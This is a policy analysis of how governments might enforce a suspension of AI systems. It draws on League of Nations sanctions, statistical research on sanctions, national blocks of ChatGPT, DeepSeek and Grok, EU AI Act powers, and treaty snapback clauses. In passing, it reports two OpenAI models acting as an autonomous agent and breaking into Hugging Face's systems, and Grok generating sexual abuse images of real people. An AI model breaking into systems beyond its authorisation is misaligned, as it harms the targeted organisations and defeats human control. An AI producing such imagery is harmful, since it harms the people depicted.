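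Mulder thinks the League's real failure was not helping Ethiopia defend itself. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued at the time for large-scale financial support, which never came. Several countries, including Britain, had refused to sell arms to either side, and lifted the ban on sales to Ethiopia only after the invasion. The criticism is fair, but it applies only partly to an AI suspension. Governments could, for example, help hospitals defend themselves against a model that a violator refused to stop, but this help would not stop the model.

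### Threats that seemed to work

The League's record with sanctions is better if threats are included. In 1921 it threatened Yugoslavia with a blockade over an incursion into northern Albania, and in 1925 it gave Greece a similar warning over a border war with Bulgaria. According to Mulder, the threat was enough both times.

Both targets were fairly weak states, and a blockade would have done Britain and France little harm. That made the threat believable, and because it worked, nobody had to carry it out. Enforcing sanctions against Italy, by contrast, might have meant a naval war. The simple model of deterrence would therefore predict the two successes. But these are only two cases, and both governments also faced other diplomatic pressure, so the threat of sanctions may not fully explain the outcomes.

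Successful threats can also lead other states to prepare. Farrell's *The Modern History of Economic Sanctions* summarises Mulder's book as arguing that League sanctions were more effective than most modern commentators accept, but that they helped provoke the territorial ambitions of Germany and Japan. A state that controls its own raw materials has less to fear from a blockade. For the same reason, a government that expects others to cut off its supply of AI chips may try harder to make its own. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* questions Mulder's picture of the period, doubting that most officials at the time believed sanctions could end war.

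### Faulty rules or unwilling governments?

Yugoslavia, Greece, Italy and Japan were all subject to Article 16 and the 1921 resolutions. Yet Japan seized Manchuria from China in 1931 without suffering any League sanctions, a double standard that Italy's delegate complained about in 1935. Because these rules applied to all four countries, they cannot explain why the League's response varied so much. The difficulty of confronting the offender can explain it, at least roughly, since Japan and Italy were great powers and Yugoslavia and Greece were not. White examined the claim that the League's design made it incapable of collective security, and found that the Covenant gave the League enough authority to act against an aggressor if its members had the political will.

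Stricter rules might still have helped. The choice of sanctions supports the case for an automatic trigger more than the finding against Italy does, since that finding took only days. Article 16 called for a complete break in trade, but governments replaced it with a list negotiated item by item. A trigger tied to fixed measures would have removed that choice, provided that governments obeyed it. The Geneva Protocol would have gone further, because Britain and France could have lost a two-thirds vote on military action, although most of the ships would still have been theirs.

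The case for immediate effect is stronger. The delays of weeks over the trade measures and months over oil mattered because the war was short. But an import ban that slowly drains a country's gold will not stop an army soon, even if it starts on the first day. Acting immediately helps most when the measure works fast, as closing the canal would have.

The oil report is the best evidence that the League needed universal membership, but it shows that the League needed the United States, not countries like Paraguay. Even American membership would not have guaranteed American help. Austria and Hungary were members and refused to take part, and the Senate, which would not let the president stop oil exports, might have refused the League too.

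A shared enforcement force would have mattered most if Britain and France were the obstacle, because in principle the other members could have used it without them. But it would have had to be strong enough to face the Italian navy, and it is hard to see which other members would have supplied it.

If unwillingness was the main cause, the case does not support any of the four conditions on its own. Britain and France could have evaded a stricter rule, much as League members had already loosened Article 16. I think unwillingness explains most of the failure, because Britain could have closed the canal and the Covenant arguably allowed it. The main exception is American oil, which Britain and France could not have controlled through the League, however determined they were.

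Even so, the rules had some effect. According to EHNE, Britain and France applied Article 16 reluctantly, under pressure from smaller members. Without a treaty obligation to appeal to, those members might not have persuaded two governments that wanted Italy's friendship to impose any sanctions. The obligation did not last long after the defeat, and White notes that a majority of the Assembly later made sanctions optional.

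## What statistical studies of sanctions show

A single case, such as the League's sanctions against Italy, does not show how much the outcome depended on the rules and how much on who the offender was. Researchers have therefore compared hundreds of cases to find what distinguishes the successful ones. Their estimates of how often sanctions work range from about 4 to 56 per cent, mostly because they define sanctions and success differently. They also disagree about whether a larger coalition helps, and this disagreement matters more for a suspension that many governments would have to enforce together.

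### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known dataset is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). It has 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador in 2000. Some cases had several targets or phases, so there are 204 episodes in total. The book scores each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the state imposing the sanctions (the "sender") achieved its goal, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success, which requires at least a 3 on both.

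By this standard, 70 episodes (34 per cent) succeeded. The standard is not very demanding, because a 9 means only that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that the sender partly achieved. Ignoring the contribution of sanctions raises the success rate to 54 per cent. So in about a fifth of the episodes, the sender got at least part of what it wanted, but mostly for other reasons.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) rechecked the 40 successes that an earlier edition had claimed among 115 cases. Pape counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands, sanctions had been threatened or used beforehand, and no other explanation was more credible. Only 5 cases passed, about 4 per cent of the 115. Force decided 18 of the others, including India's dispute with the princely state of Hyderabad, which Indian troops conquered in four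 days in 1948. In 8 cases the target made no meaningful concession, 6 did not meet Pape's definition of economic sanctions (most were ordinary trade disputes), and 3 were unclear.

The cases Pape rejected include the League's apparent successes of the 1920s. In his account, Yugoslavia gave way to an Italian military threat. Greece gave way when the League threatened a naval demonstration, after its Council had decided against economic sanctions. That weakens both cases as evidence for sanctions, although a League naval threat would still be a kind of collective enforcement.

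Pape rechecked only the cases that had been counted as successes, so his method could lower the success rate but not raise it. He also did not count sanctions as successful when they weakened a state that then lost a war. That is reasonable for judging how useful sanctions are on their own, which was Pape's question, but less so if governments mean to use them alongside other measures.

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, collected 1,412 cases, nearly half of them trade disputes. States threatened sanctions but never imposed them in 567 cases. If success means the target gave in at least partly, the rate is 27 per cent of all cases, or 38 per cent of the 1,024 with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises the rates to 41 and 56 per cent, but the sender usually gives something up in a settlement too.

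How researchers divide up cases also affects the totals. Morgan and colleagues treat each target as a separate case, so one American campaign to exempt its citizens from the International Criminal Court accounts for 71 of the 186 non-trade cases from 2000 to 2005.

The largest dataset, the Global Sanctions Data Base, has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 in its fourth release (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). For an earlier release, The New York Times (2022) reported that senders had fully achieved about 35 per cent of their stated goals and at least partly achieved about half. The database's economists judge success largely from official statements, so they may count some goals that senders achieved for reasons other than sanctions. That would explain why their figure for at least partial success is close to the 54 per cent that Hufbauer and colleagues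 get when they ignore how much the sanctions contributed. Felbermayr, Yalcin and colleagues found in *The global sanctions data base* that the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell.

### Do larger coalitions do better?

Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) reviewed the statistical work of the time and reported that no test had found a significant positive link between cooperation between countries and the success of sanctions. At least four studies had found that the successful episodes were those with the least cooperation. Kaempfer and Lowenberg's *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions* (1999) also concluded that multilateral sanctions can do more economic damage and yet are often less effective politically. These findings are surprising because a target that loses only one trading partner can turn to others, and a demand from many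 governments looks less like one state's self-interest.

Faulty data do not seem to explain this. In the 110 episodes that Drezner examined, senders with no partners accounted on average for 18 per cent of the target's trade, and coalitions with significant cooperation for 56 per cent. Those coalitions therefore had more trade to withhold, although only 10 of the 110 episodes had that much cooperation.

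Drezner considered three explanations for why sanctions by coalitions might fail. States might seek partners mainly in disputes where the target is least willing to yield. A coalition might find it so hard to agree on its demands that it cannot later compromise with the target. Or the coalition might fall apart once sanctions begin, as firms evade them and governments that joined in the heat of a crisis come under pressure to resume trade. The tests favoured the third explanation. A target that expects the coalition to fall apart has reason to wait rather than concede. Coalitions without the support of an international organisation did significantly worse than a single state acting alone.

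Coalitions with the support of an international organisation did better than a single state. Drezner thinks these organisations hold a coalition together mainly through reassurance, not by punishing members that defect. Governments can use them to learn what the others are doing, resist lobbying at home, and compensate the members that lose the most. If he is right, this would help an AI suspension, because reassurance avoids some of the second-order free-rider problem, in which each state wants others to do the punishing. His view also fits the earlier example in which a state joins only if it is confident enough that every other state will enforce.

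The political scientist Lisa Martin found in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) that the state leading a sanctions coalition usually has to give up a lot to win other governments' support. The United States, for example, forgave large debts to obtain and enforce the UN sanctions against Iraq in the early 1990s. Martin argued that these sacrifices can be useful, because a leading state that visibly makes them is more believable when it promises not to back out. She also argued that other states are more likely to join when an international institution calls for the sanctions. A government that asked others to shut down AI systems while its own companies kept running similar ones would find it hard to make such a promise believable.

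The evidence for multilateral sanctions is stronger in newer data. Bapat and Morgan (2009), using a dataset that includes threats, found that multilateral sanctions succeed more often than unilateral ones. In the version of the dataset that Morgan and colleagues later published, targets gave in at least partly in 51 per cent of multilateral cases with a known outcome, compared with 31 per cent of unilateral ones.

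Bapat and Morgan also found that the advantage depends on how many issues are in dispute and whether an international institution is involved. Coalition members all want the same thing when they make a single demand, but they may rank several demands differently, and the target can then try to split the coalition by satisfying only some members. An institution can help by settling the common demands in advance. An order to stop one named AI system would be a fairly simple demand, at least until governments attached trade or security disputes to it.

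The raw difference between 51 and 31 per cent does not show that adding members causes success. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) used an older version of the same data to test 18 factors proposed by earlier studies, running a regression on every combination of them, 262,143 in all. It did this separately for threats, for imposed sanctions, and for both together. Only the involvement of an international institution and major costs to the target were consistently linked to success in all three analyses. Having more than one sender had no consistent effect.

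This broadly fits Drezner's view that what holds a coalition together matters more than its size. But governments may bring to an institution mainly the disputes on which they already agree, and that agreement would then explain part of the success.

### Selection effects

Sanctions are not assigned at random, so the cases in a dataset can mislead even if every one of them is coded correctly. One problem is that broad coalitions may form for the hardest cases. The figures from Hufbauer and colleagues show signs of this. They rate cooperation with the main sender from 1 (none) to 4 (significant):

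| Goal of the sanctions | Success rate | Average cooperation in successes | Average cooperation in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 51% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Regime change or democratisation | 31% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 21% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Weakening the target's military | 31% | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Other major policy change | 30% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| All episodes | 34% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

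Across all cases, cooperation shows no effect on success. But senders mostly act alone when their goals are modest, such as the release of a political prisoner, and these are the goals they most often achieve. Any comparison of all coalitions with all lone senders therefore partly compares hard cases with easy ones. In the bottom three categories of goal, the successes had more cooperation than the failures, but those categories contain only 23 successes in total, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

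Drezner rejected the "hardest cases" explanation, but nobody can directly observe how determined a target is, so the tests had to rely on indirect measures, such as whether the dispute concerned territory. Coalitions may well take on harder cases and also decay.

The other problem is that a successful threat never becomes a sanction. In Morgan and colleagues' data, 45 per cent of successes, including negotiated settlements, came before the sender imposed any sanctions. A study of imposed sanctions alone misses these successes and can rank senders in the wrong order. Suppose an international institution and a single state each threaten 100 states. Of the states the institution threatens, 60 give in at once, and 10 of the remaining 40 give in after it imposes sanctions. Of those the single state threatens, 10 give in at once, and 27 of the remaining 90 give in after it imposes sanctions. The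 institution succeeds 70 times and the single state 37 times, but among imposed sanctions alone, the institution's success rate is 25 per cent and the single state's is 30 per cent.

This could explain why the early studies, which relied mainly on imposed sanctions, found no benefit from cooperation. It also matters for judging a standing agreement to suspend AI, which would succeed most fully if nobody ever tried to violate it. Morgan and colleagues deliberately counted standing threats, such as American laws that penalise any state that tests a nuclear device, only once a particular state broke the rule. Otherwise every state that had never considered a test would have counted as a success. This is a sensible way to build a dataset, but it leaves general deterrence largely unmeasured. Hufbauer and colleagues cite one attempt to measure it, which found that sanctions against one party to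 a military conflict modestly deterred that party and similar countries from starting new conflicts over the next five years.

### Changing a government's mind and stopping an activity

Most of these success rates measure coercion, which works only if the target government decides to give in. Enforcing an AI suspension sometimes doesn't require that decision, because a chip embargo works if it leaves a state unable to complete a training run, even if the government never agrees to stop.

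Pape treats depriving an enemy of resources as a separate strategy. He calls it economic warfare, or a strategic embargo if it withholds only certain critical goods. In his view, the blockade of Germany in the First World War failed as a sanction because it did not turn the German public against the war, but succeeded as economic warfare because it contributed to Germany's military defeat. Pape did not count such successes, so the 4 per cent figure is almost no evidence of how often denial works.

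The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, divided the UN's targeted sanctions into 56 episodes and judged each by its purpose. Sanctions were effective about 10 per cent of the time when meant to coerce a change of behaviour, and about 27 per cent of the time when meant to signal disapproval or to constrain the target, for example by cutting off money or critical goods. Constraint therefore seems easier than coercion, but it was still ineffective in most cases.

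Leakage also does more damage to sanctions meant to constrain a state than to sanctions meant to pressure it. A government under pressure may give in once its losses are large enough, even if some goods still get through, but a state that needs 20,000 chips can ignore the embargo once it has smuggled them in. Recent evidence from Russia is discouraging. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the costs of Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey have fallen, which may offset the effects of Western sanctions.

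The two aims also differ in how long sanctions must last. A coalition that wins a concession can usually lift its sanctions, while one that relies on constraint has to keep them in place for as long as it wants the activity stopped. Morgan and colleagues found that half of the cases with a known end date were over within about a year, and 95 per cent within nine years. These cases provide enough evidence to judge a suspension lasting months, but few precedents for one lasting decades.

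The UN embargo on Iraq, one of the longer examples, began in 1990 with almost universal participation. After the Gulf War, its main purpose was to deprive Iraq of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Hufbauer and colleagues describe the coalition as badly frayed by 1999, despite the Security Council's backing. Yet inspectors who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme. The embargo was only partly responsible, because UN weapons inspections and air strikes had also contributed.

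## How countries and companies have suspended AI systems so far

Governments have already suspended AI services several times, so there is evidence to draw on besides trade sanctions. In each case, a single authority acted under its own law, without a treaty or joint order. The suspensions only stopped people in that authority's territory from using the model, which remained available to everyone else.

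### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority used Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national regulator limit or ban data processing. One of its complaints, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Italian supervisory authority temporarily suspended ChatGPT* (2023), was that OpenAI did not properly inform users about what it did with their data.

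The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. It concerned data, but a chatbot has to process what users type in order to answer them, so OpenAI could hardly comply and keep serving Italy. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI itself blocked users there and offered to cooperate. According to Mondaq's *The DPA suspends ChatGPT service in Italy* (2023), the authority issued a second order on 11 April, after a meeting, which gave OpenAI until 30 April to carry out a list of agreed measures. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI told users more about how it used their data and gave them a way to object.

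DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was less cooperative. The Italian authority sent it questions on 28 January 2025. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* summarises the reply, which came the next day. DeepSeek said that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The authority found that the website still worked and that registered users could log in. On 30 January it used Article 58(2)(f) again, with immediate effect. The order called this limit "definitive", whereas ChatGPT's had been provisional, and set no conditions for lifting it. Defying the order can bring criminal penalties and fines, but Italy would have had trouble collecting fines from DeepSeek because the company had not appointed a representative in the EU.

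South Korea achieved more by negotiating. DeepSeek's app became unavailable in Korean app stores on 15 February 2025. PBS News' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) describes this as a pause by the company while it worked with the regulator. ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) reports that the website stayed open. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after ten weeks. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that by then DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations.

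Other governments banned DeepSeek only on their own devices. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* lists Taiwan, Australia, and four American states. It adds that software is hard to ban because virtual private networks can hide a user's location.

DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models, so others could run their own copies. This almost helped a privacy regulator, because a copy on an Italian server sends no data to China. But for a regulator worried about what the model could do, those copies would have been a much bigger problem than the website.

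### The Grok blocks

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into his social network X. In the second half of December 2025 it gained an image-editing feature, and users began telling it to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, says it produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

A European Commission spokesman called Grok's output "illegal" and "appalling" in early January, according to NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'*. But the first countries to block Grok were in Southeast Asia.

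| Authority | Date in 2026 | Action | Access returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Blocked Grok | 1 February, after 22 days |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Blocked Grok | 23 January, after 12 days |
| United Kingdom | 12 January | Opened a formal investigation | No block |
| Philippines | 16 January | Blocked Grok's website | 21 January, after 5 days |
| European Commission | January | Opened a formal investigation | No block |

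All three blocks relied on laws that predated the scandal. Indonesia used a 2020 regulation that bars online services from containing or spreading prohibited material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*. Malaysia used a 1998 communications law, and the Philippines used a 2012 cybercrime law.

Malaysia's regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. When these produced no effective remedy, it told internet providers to restrict Grok's website and mobile app, as the communications minister explained in Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*. The rest of X stayed open. The Philippine block was less effective, as BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2026) reported that Grok still worked inside X, although some X app users were getting connection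 errors.

The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia restored access to Grok after receiving assurances from xAI or X. xAI agreed to remove the features for making deepfakes and pornography from its Philippine service, according to The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes* (2026). A Philippine official said his agency had checked the safeguards, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). The Malaysian regulator said it lifted its block because of X's own confirmation that the required safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia restored access on condition that X kept a written commitment, and an official quoted in VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* said the ministry could review the decision at any time.

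Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, suggests that these three countries moved first because of political incentives, concern for reputation, and their governments' experience of blocking pornography, gambling and illegal sales online. Indonesia's ministry, for example, blocked over 2.7 million items in 2025, about three quarters of them related to gambling, according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). Trajano doubts that religious conservatism explains the three countries' early action, because other conservative societies did nothing similar.

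Britain's regulator, Ofcom, moved quickly at first, contacting X on 5 January and giving it four days to answer. But British law then requires Ofcom to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply before it rules. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), only a court can order internet providers to block a site, and only in the most serious cases. These steps take time, but they also protect lawful services, including newspapers, from a ministry that could otherwise block them overnight.

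### Did the response to Grok fail?

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* argues that the global response to Grok's images failed even though this was "an easy case". No country treats child sexual abuse material as protected speech, and major governments reacted within days. But each government could act only within its own borders, and xAI stopped the images only where they were illegal. The article attributes the failure to missing infrastructure rather than a lack of political will.

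Indonesia's block stopped people there from using Grok, but users in other countries could still upload photographs of Indonesians to it. The United States had the most direct authority over Grok's developer, xAI, which is based there. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter, and some senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

Still, the pressure had some effect beyond the three countries. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Grok limited its image tools to paying users in the same week as the first block. According to BitPinas, X also announced technical restrictions on images of real people in revealing clothing. Critics thought the limit to paying users was inadequate, and an announcement is weak evidence of how a model will behave. The response failed to prevent the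 harm, since thousands of images were already in circulation, but it at least partly succeeded in making the company change its product.

The argument that infrastructure was missing is less convincing. Just Security proposes a rapid-response network in which national AI safety institutes would share data on incidents within 24 to 48 hours. But in this case the images were on a public social network, and regulators in London, Brussels and Kuala Lumpur all knew about them by the first week of January. A second proposal would have helped more, because it would oblige governments to respond once a counterpart reported a serious harm. However, they would only have to act within their "domestic capabilities". A reluctant government could interpret that phrase to suit itself, much as League members did when each judged for itself whether Article 16 applied.

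The Commission also had considerable power, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets it fine a company up to 6 per cent of its yearly global revenue. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that X had produced three annual reports without assessing Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the investigation opened, Vergnolle was still waiting for its outcome and described intense American pressure on Europe to enforce the Act less. A faster exchange of data would not have relieved that pressure. The EU did ban AI systems that generate such images, and the ban took effect on 2 December, nearly a year after the scandal began.

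Grok was also an easy case because xAI could comply by removing one feature, whereas if it had refused, it would have lost access to whole markets. OpenAI had a similar reason to satisfy Italy, and DeepSeek to satisfy South Korea. No government insisted on keeping any of these services running unchanged. A state secretly training a model for its armed forces does not need customers in Indonesia, so an Indonesian block would not hurt it. The suspensions show that authorities acting separately can win modest changes from companies that want access to their markets, but they provide almost no evidence about stopping a determined state.

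An access block also protects a country only from harm done by its own users. This partly addresses privacy concerns, but if criminals abroad are using a model to attack Malaysian hospitals, cutting off Malaysian users does not stop them.

### The EU's power to take a model off the market

The AI Act lets the European Commission act for all 27 EU members. Its strongest powers under the Act concern general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91 and conduct its own evaluation of a model under Article 92. Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

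The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are the products built on models. The terms presumably work in much the same way for the models themselves. Withdrawal keeps a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall covers systems that customers already have, which the provider must take back, take out of service or disable. A developer could quickly recall a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies that other people made from published weights.

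These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, two OpenAI models working as an autonomous agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a European trade association that called Europe's response "silence". The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

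The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 29 August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing, and went to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have ordered any model off the market.

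Article 93 allows the Commission to act but does not require it to, so the Commission would still have to decide whether to suspend a model after a dangerous test result. A withdrawal would apply only to the EU market. The developer could keep training the model in Texas and selling it in Brazil, although losing customers in 27 countries might persuade it to stop. The Commission would also have to expect retaliation. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price".

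### Restraint by the companies themselves

Companies can also suspend their own work voluntarily. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers publicly committed to supporting a slowdown in frontier development. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed these commitments. A company will find it hard to keep such a commitment if its rivals carry on, so each has reason to seek assurances from the others.

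Those assurances can create an antitrust problem. American law lets a company slow down on its own but generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They claimed that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The outcome may depend largely on whether the companies made a deal or merely said similar things in public.

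The suit exposes a difficulty for companies in a trust dilemma, where each will hold back only if it trusts its rivals to do the same. The more specific and reliable their assurances to each other are, the more those assurances resemble an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A government order to suspend would largely avoid the problem, because companies obeying it would not be making a private agreement.

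The American government chose a much weaker measure. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and Musk's AI company signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which calls for strong internal controls and outside auditors. Trump described it as "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord contains no consequences for a company that ignores it.

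The accord's wording is weak too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, points out that the signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. An auditor could not find a company in breach of wording like that. The word "will" appears in one promise, that the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, and antitrust lawyers tend to worry about regular meetings between competitors. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to the companies' leaders. The government would then at least know when a company was ignoring the accord, though it would still need a law that let it act.

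## Automatic triggering in treaties and sanctions regimes

Most international bodies can punish a state only after a vote in favour. In the UN Security Council, a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, so one permanent member can protect any violator. Governments and scholars have proposed several ways to avoid this problem. A treaty can abolish the veto and let a majority decide. It can fix the response in advance, so that members are obliged to carry it out as soon as the violation happens. Or it can reverse the vote, so that the penalty takes effect unless the body votes to stop it.

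Under a reversed voting rule, the violator and its allies must gather the votes to stop a penalty, whereas normally the states that want the penalty must gather the votes to impose it. In the Security Council, a permanent member that favours the penalty can veto a resolution that would stop it. Someone must still start the process, and someone must carry out the penalty.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up in exchange for international control of atomic energy. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority to own or manage all atomic work that could endanger world security and to license and inspect the rest. Violations would include possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing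 one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. The treaty would fix the penalties in advance, and no state could veto them.

Baruch's argument against the veto was mainly about time. He told the commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." A state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

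The plan was less automatic than it sounds, because Baruch did not say who would carry out the punishment. In the version the commission later adopted, the authority would report serious violations to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). A grave violation might also give states a right of self-defence. Either way, national governments would have had to punish the violator.

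In *International Control of Atomic Weapons*, a chapter of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), the political scientist William T. R. Fox considered a fully automatic response, in which every state with atomic bombs would promise to retaliate against any state that used one illegally. Fox thought the Security Council would have no time to act after such an attack, and could not act at all if the attacker was a great power with a veto. The promise would bypass the veto by relying on the right of collective self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Fox noted that if retaliation were the only safeguard, states could build as many bombs as they liked. The promise would also have meant little in 1946, when no other state had a bomb with which to retaliate against the United States.

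Baruch's emphasis on punishment had critics inside the American government, including Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Acheson had chaired the committee whose report Baruch adapted, and that report had left sanctions out. Ross, in *Memorandum of Conversation*, recorded Acheson's view in November 1946 that no sanction is automatic, because there is no marshal or sheriff to enforce the law against states. Acheson thought that if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the world would divide into two blocs and go to war, which was already the situation without a treaty. He still wanted an enforcement system but warned against relying on it too heavily.

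At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said the Soviet Union objected to dropping the requirement in Article 27 of the Charter that the five permanent members agree on sanctions. He argued that this would violate the Charter and sow suspicion among the great powers by assuming that they were the likely violators. He agreed that the Council should punish violators, with sanctions if necessary, and that the control body could decide some matters by majority. He also wanted a convention banning atomic weapons before states worked out the details of control.

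The United States had taken a similar position on the veto about a year earlier. While drafting the Charter, American experts had looked for a way to let the Council override one permanent member on security matters. They gave up because the administration would not let the Council order U.S. forces into action without U.S. consent.

The commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote exaggerates the support for Baruch, since Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* had reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility. On 22 June 1948 the Security Council voted nine to two for the majority's plan, but the Soviet Union vetoed it (US State Department, 1948). The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb the following year.

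The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without its ban on vetoes. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure had more than one sufficient cause. The two governments distrusted each other, and by mid-1946 the American administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in the plan's timetable. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States would have given up little until later and could have abandoned the process with little to lose. Both governments therefore wanted a way out.

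### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. In return, Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the UN's sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new ones, so the resolution included a "snapback" clause, which works in four steps:

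1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance".
2. A thirty-day clock starts.
3. Before the thirty days are up, the Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which any permanent member can veto.
4. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return.

Nobody has to vote for sanctions, and the state giving notice does not have to convince others that its complaint is justified. A participant with a veto, such as Britain or France, could restore the sanctions on its own.

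The United States tried to trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal. It argued that it still had the right to do so because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members disagreed, and almost no government treated the sanctions as restored.

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. As Council president, South Korea put the required resolution to a vote on 19 September. Only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it, according to SGGP's *HĐBA LHQ bác bỏ nghị quyết ngăn tái áp đặt trừng phạt*. It needed nine votes, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese draft that would have delayed the process by six months also received only four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according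 to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

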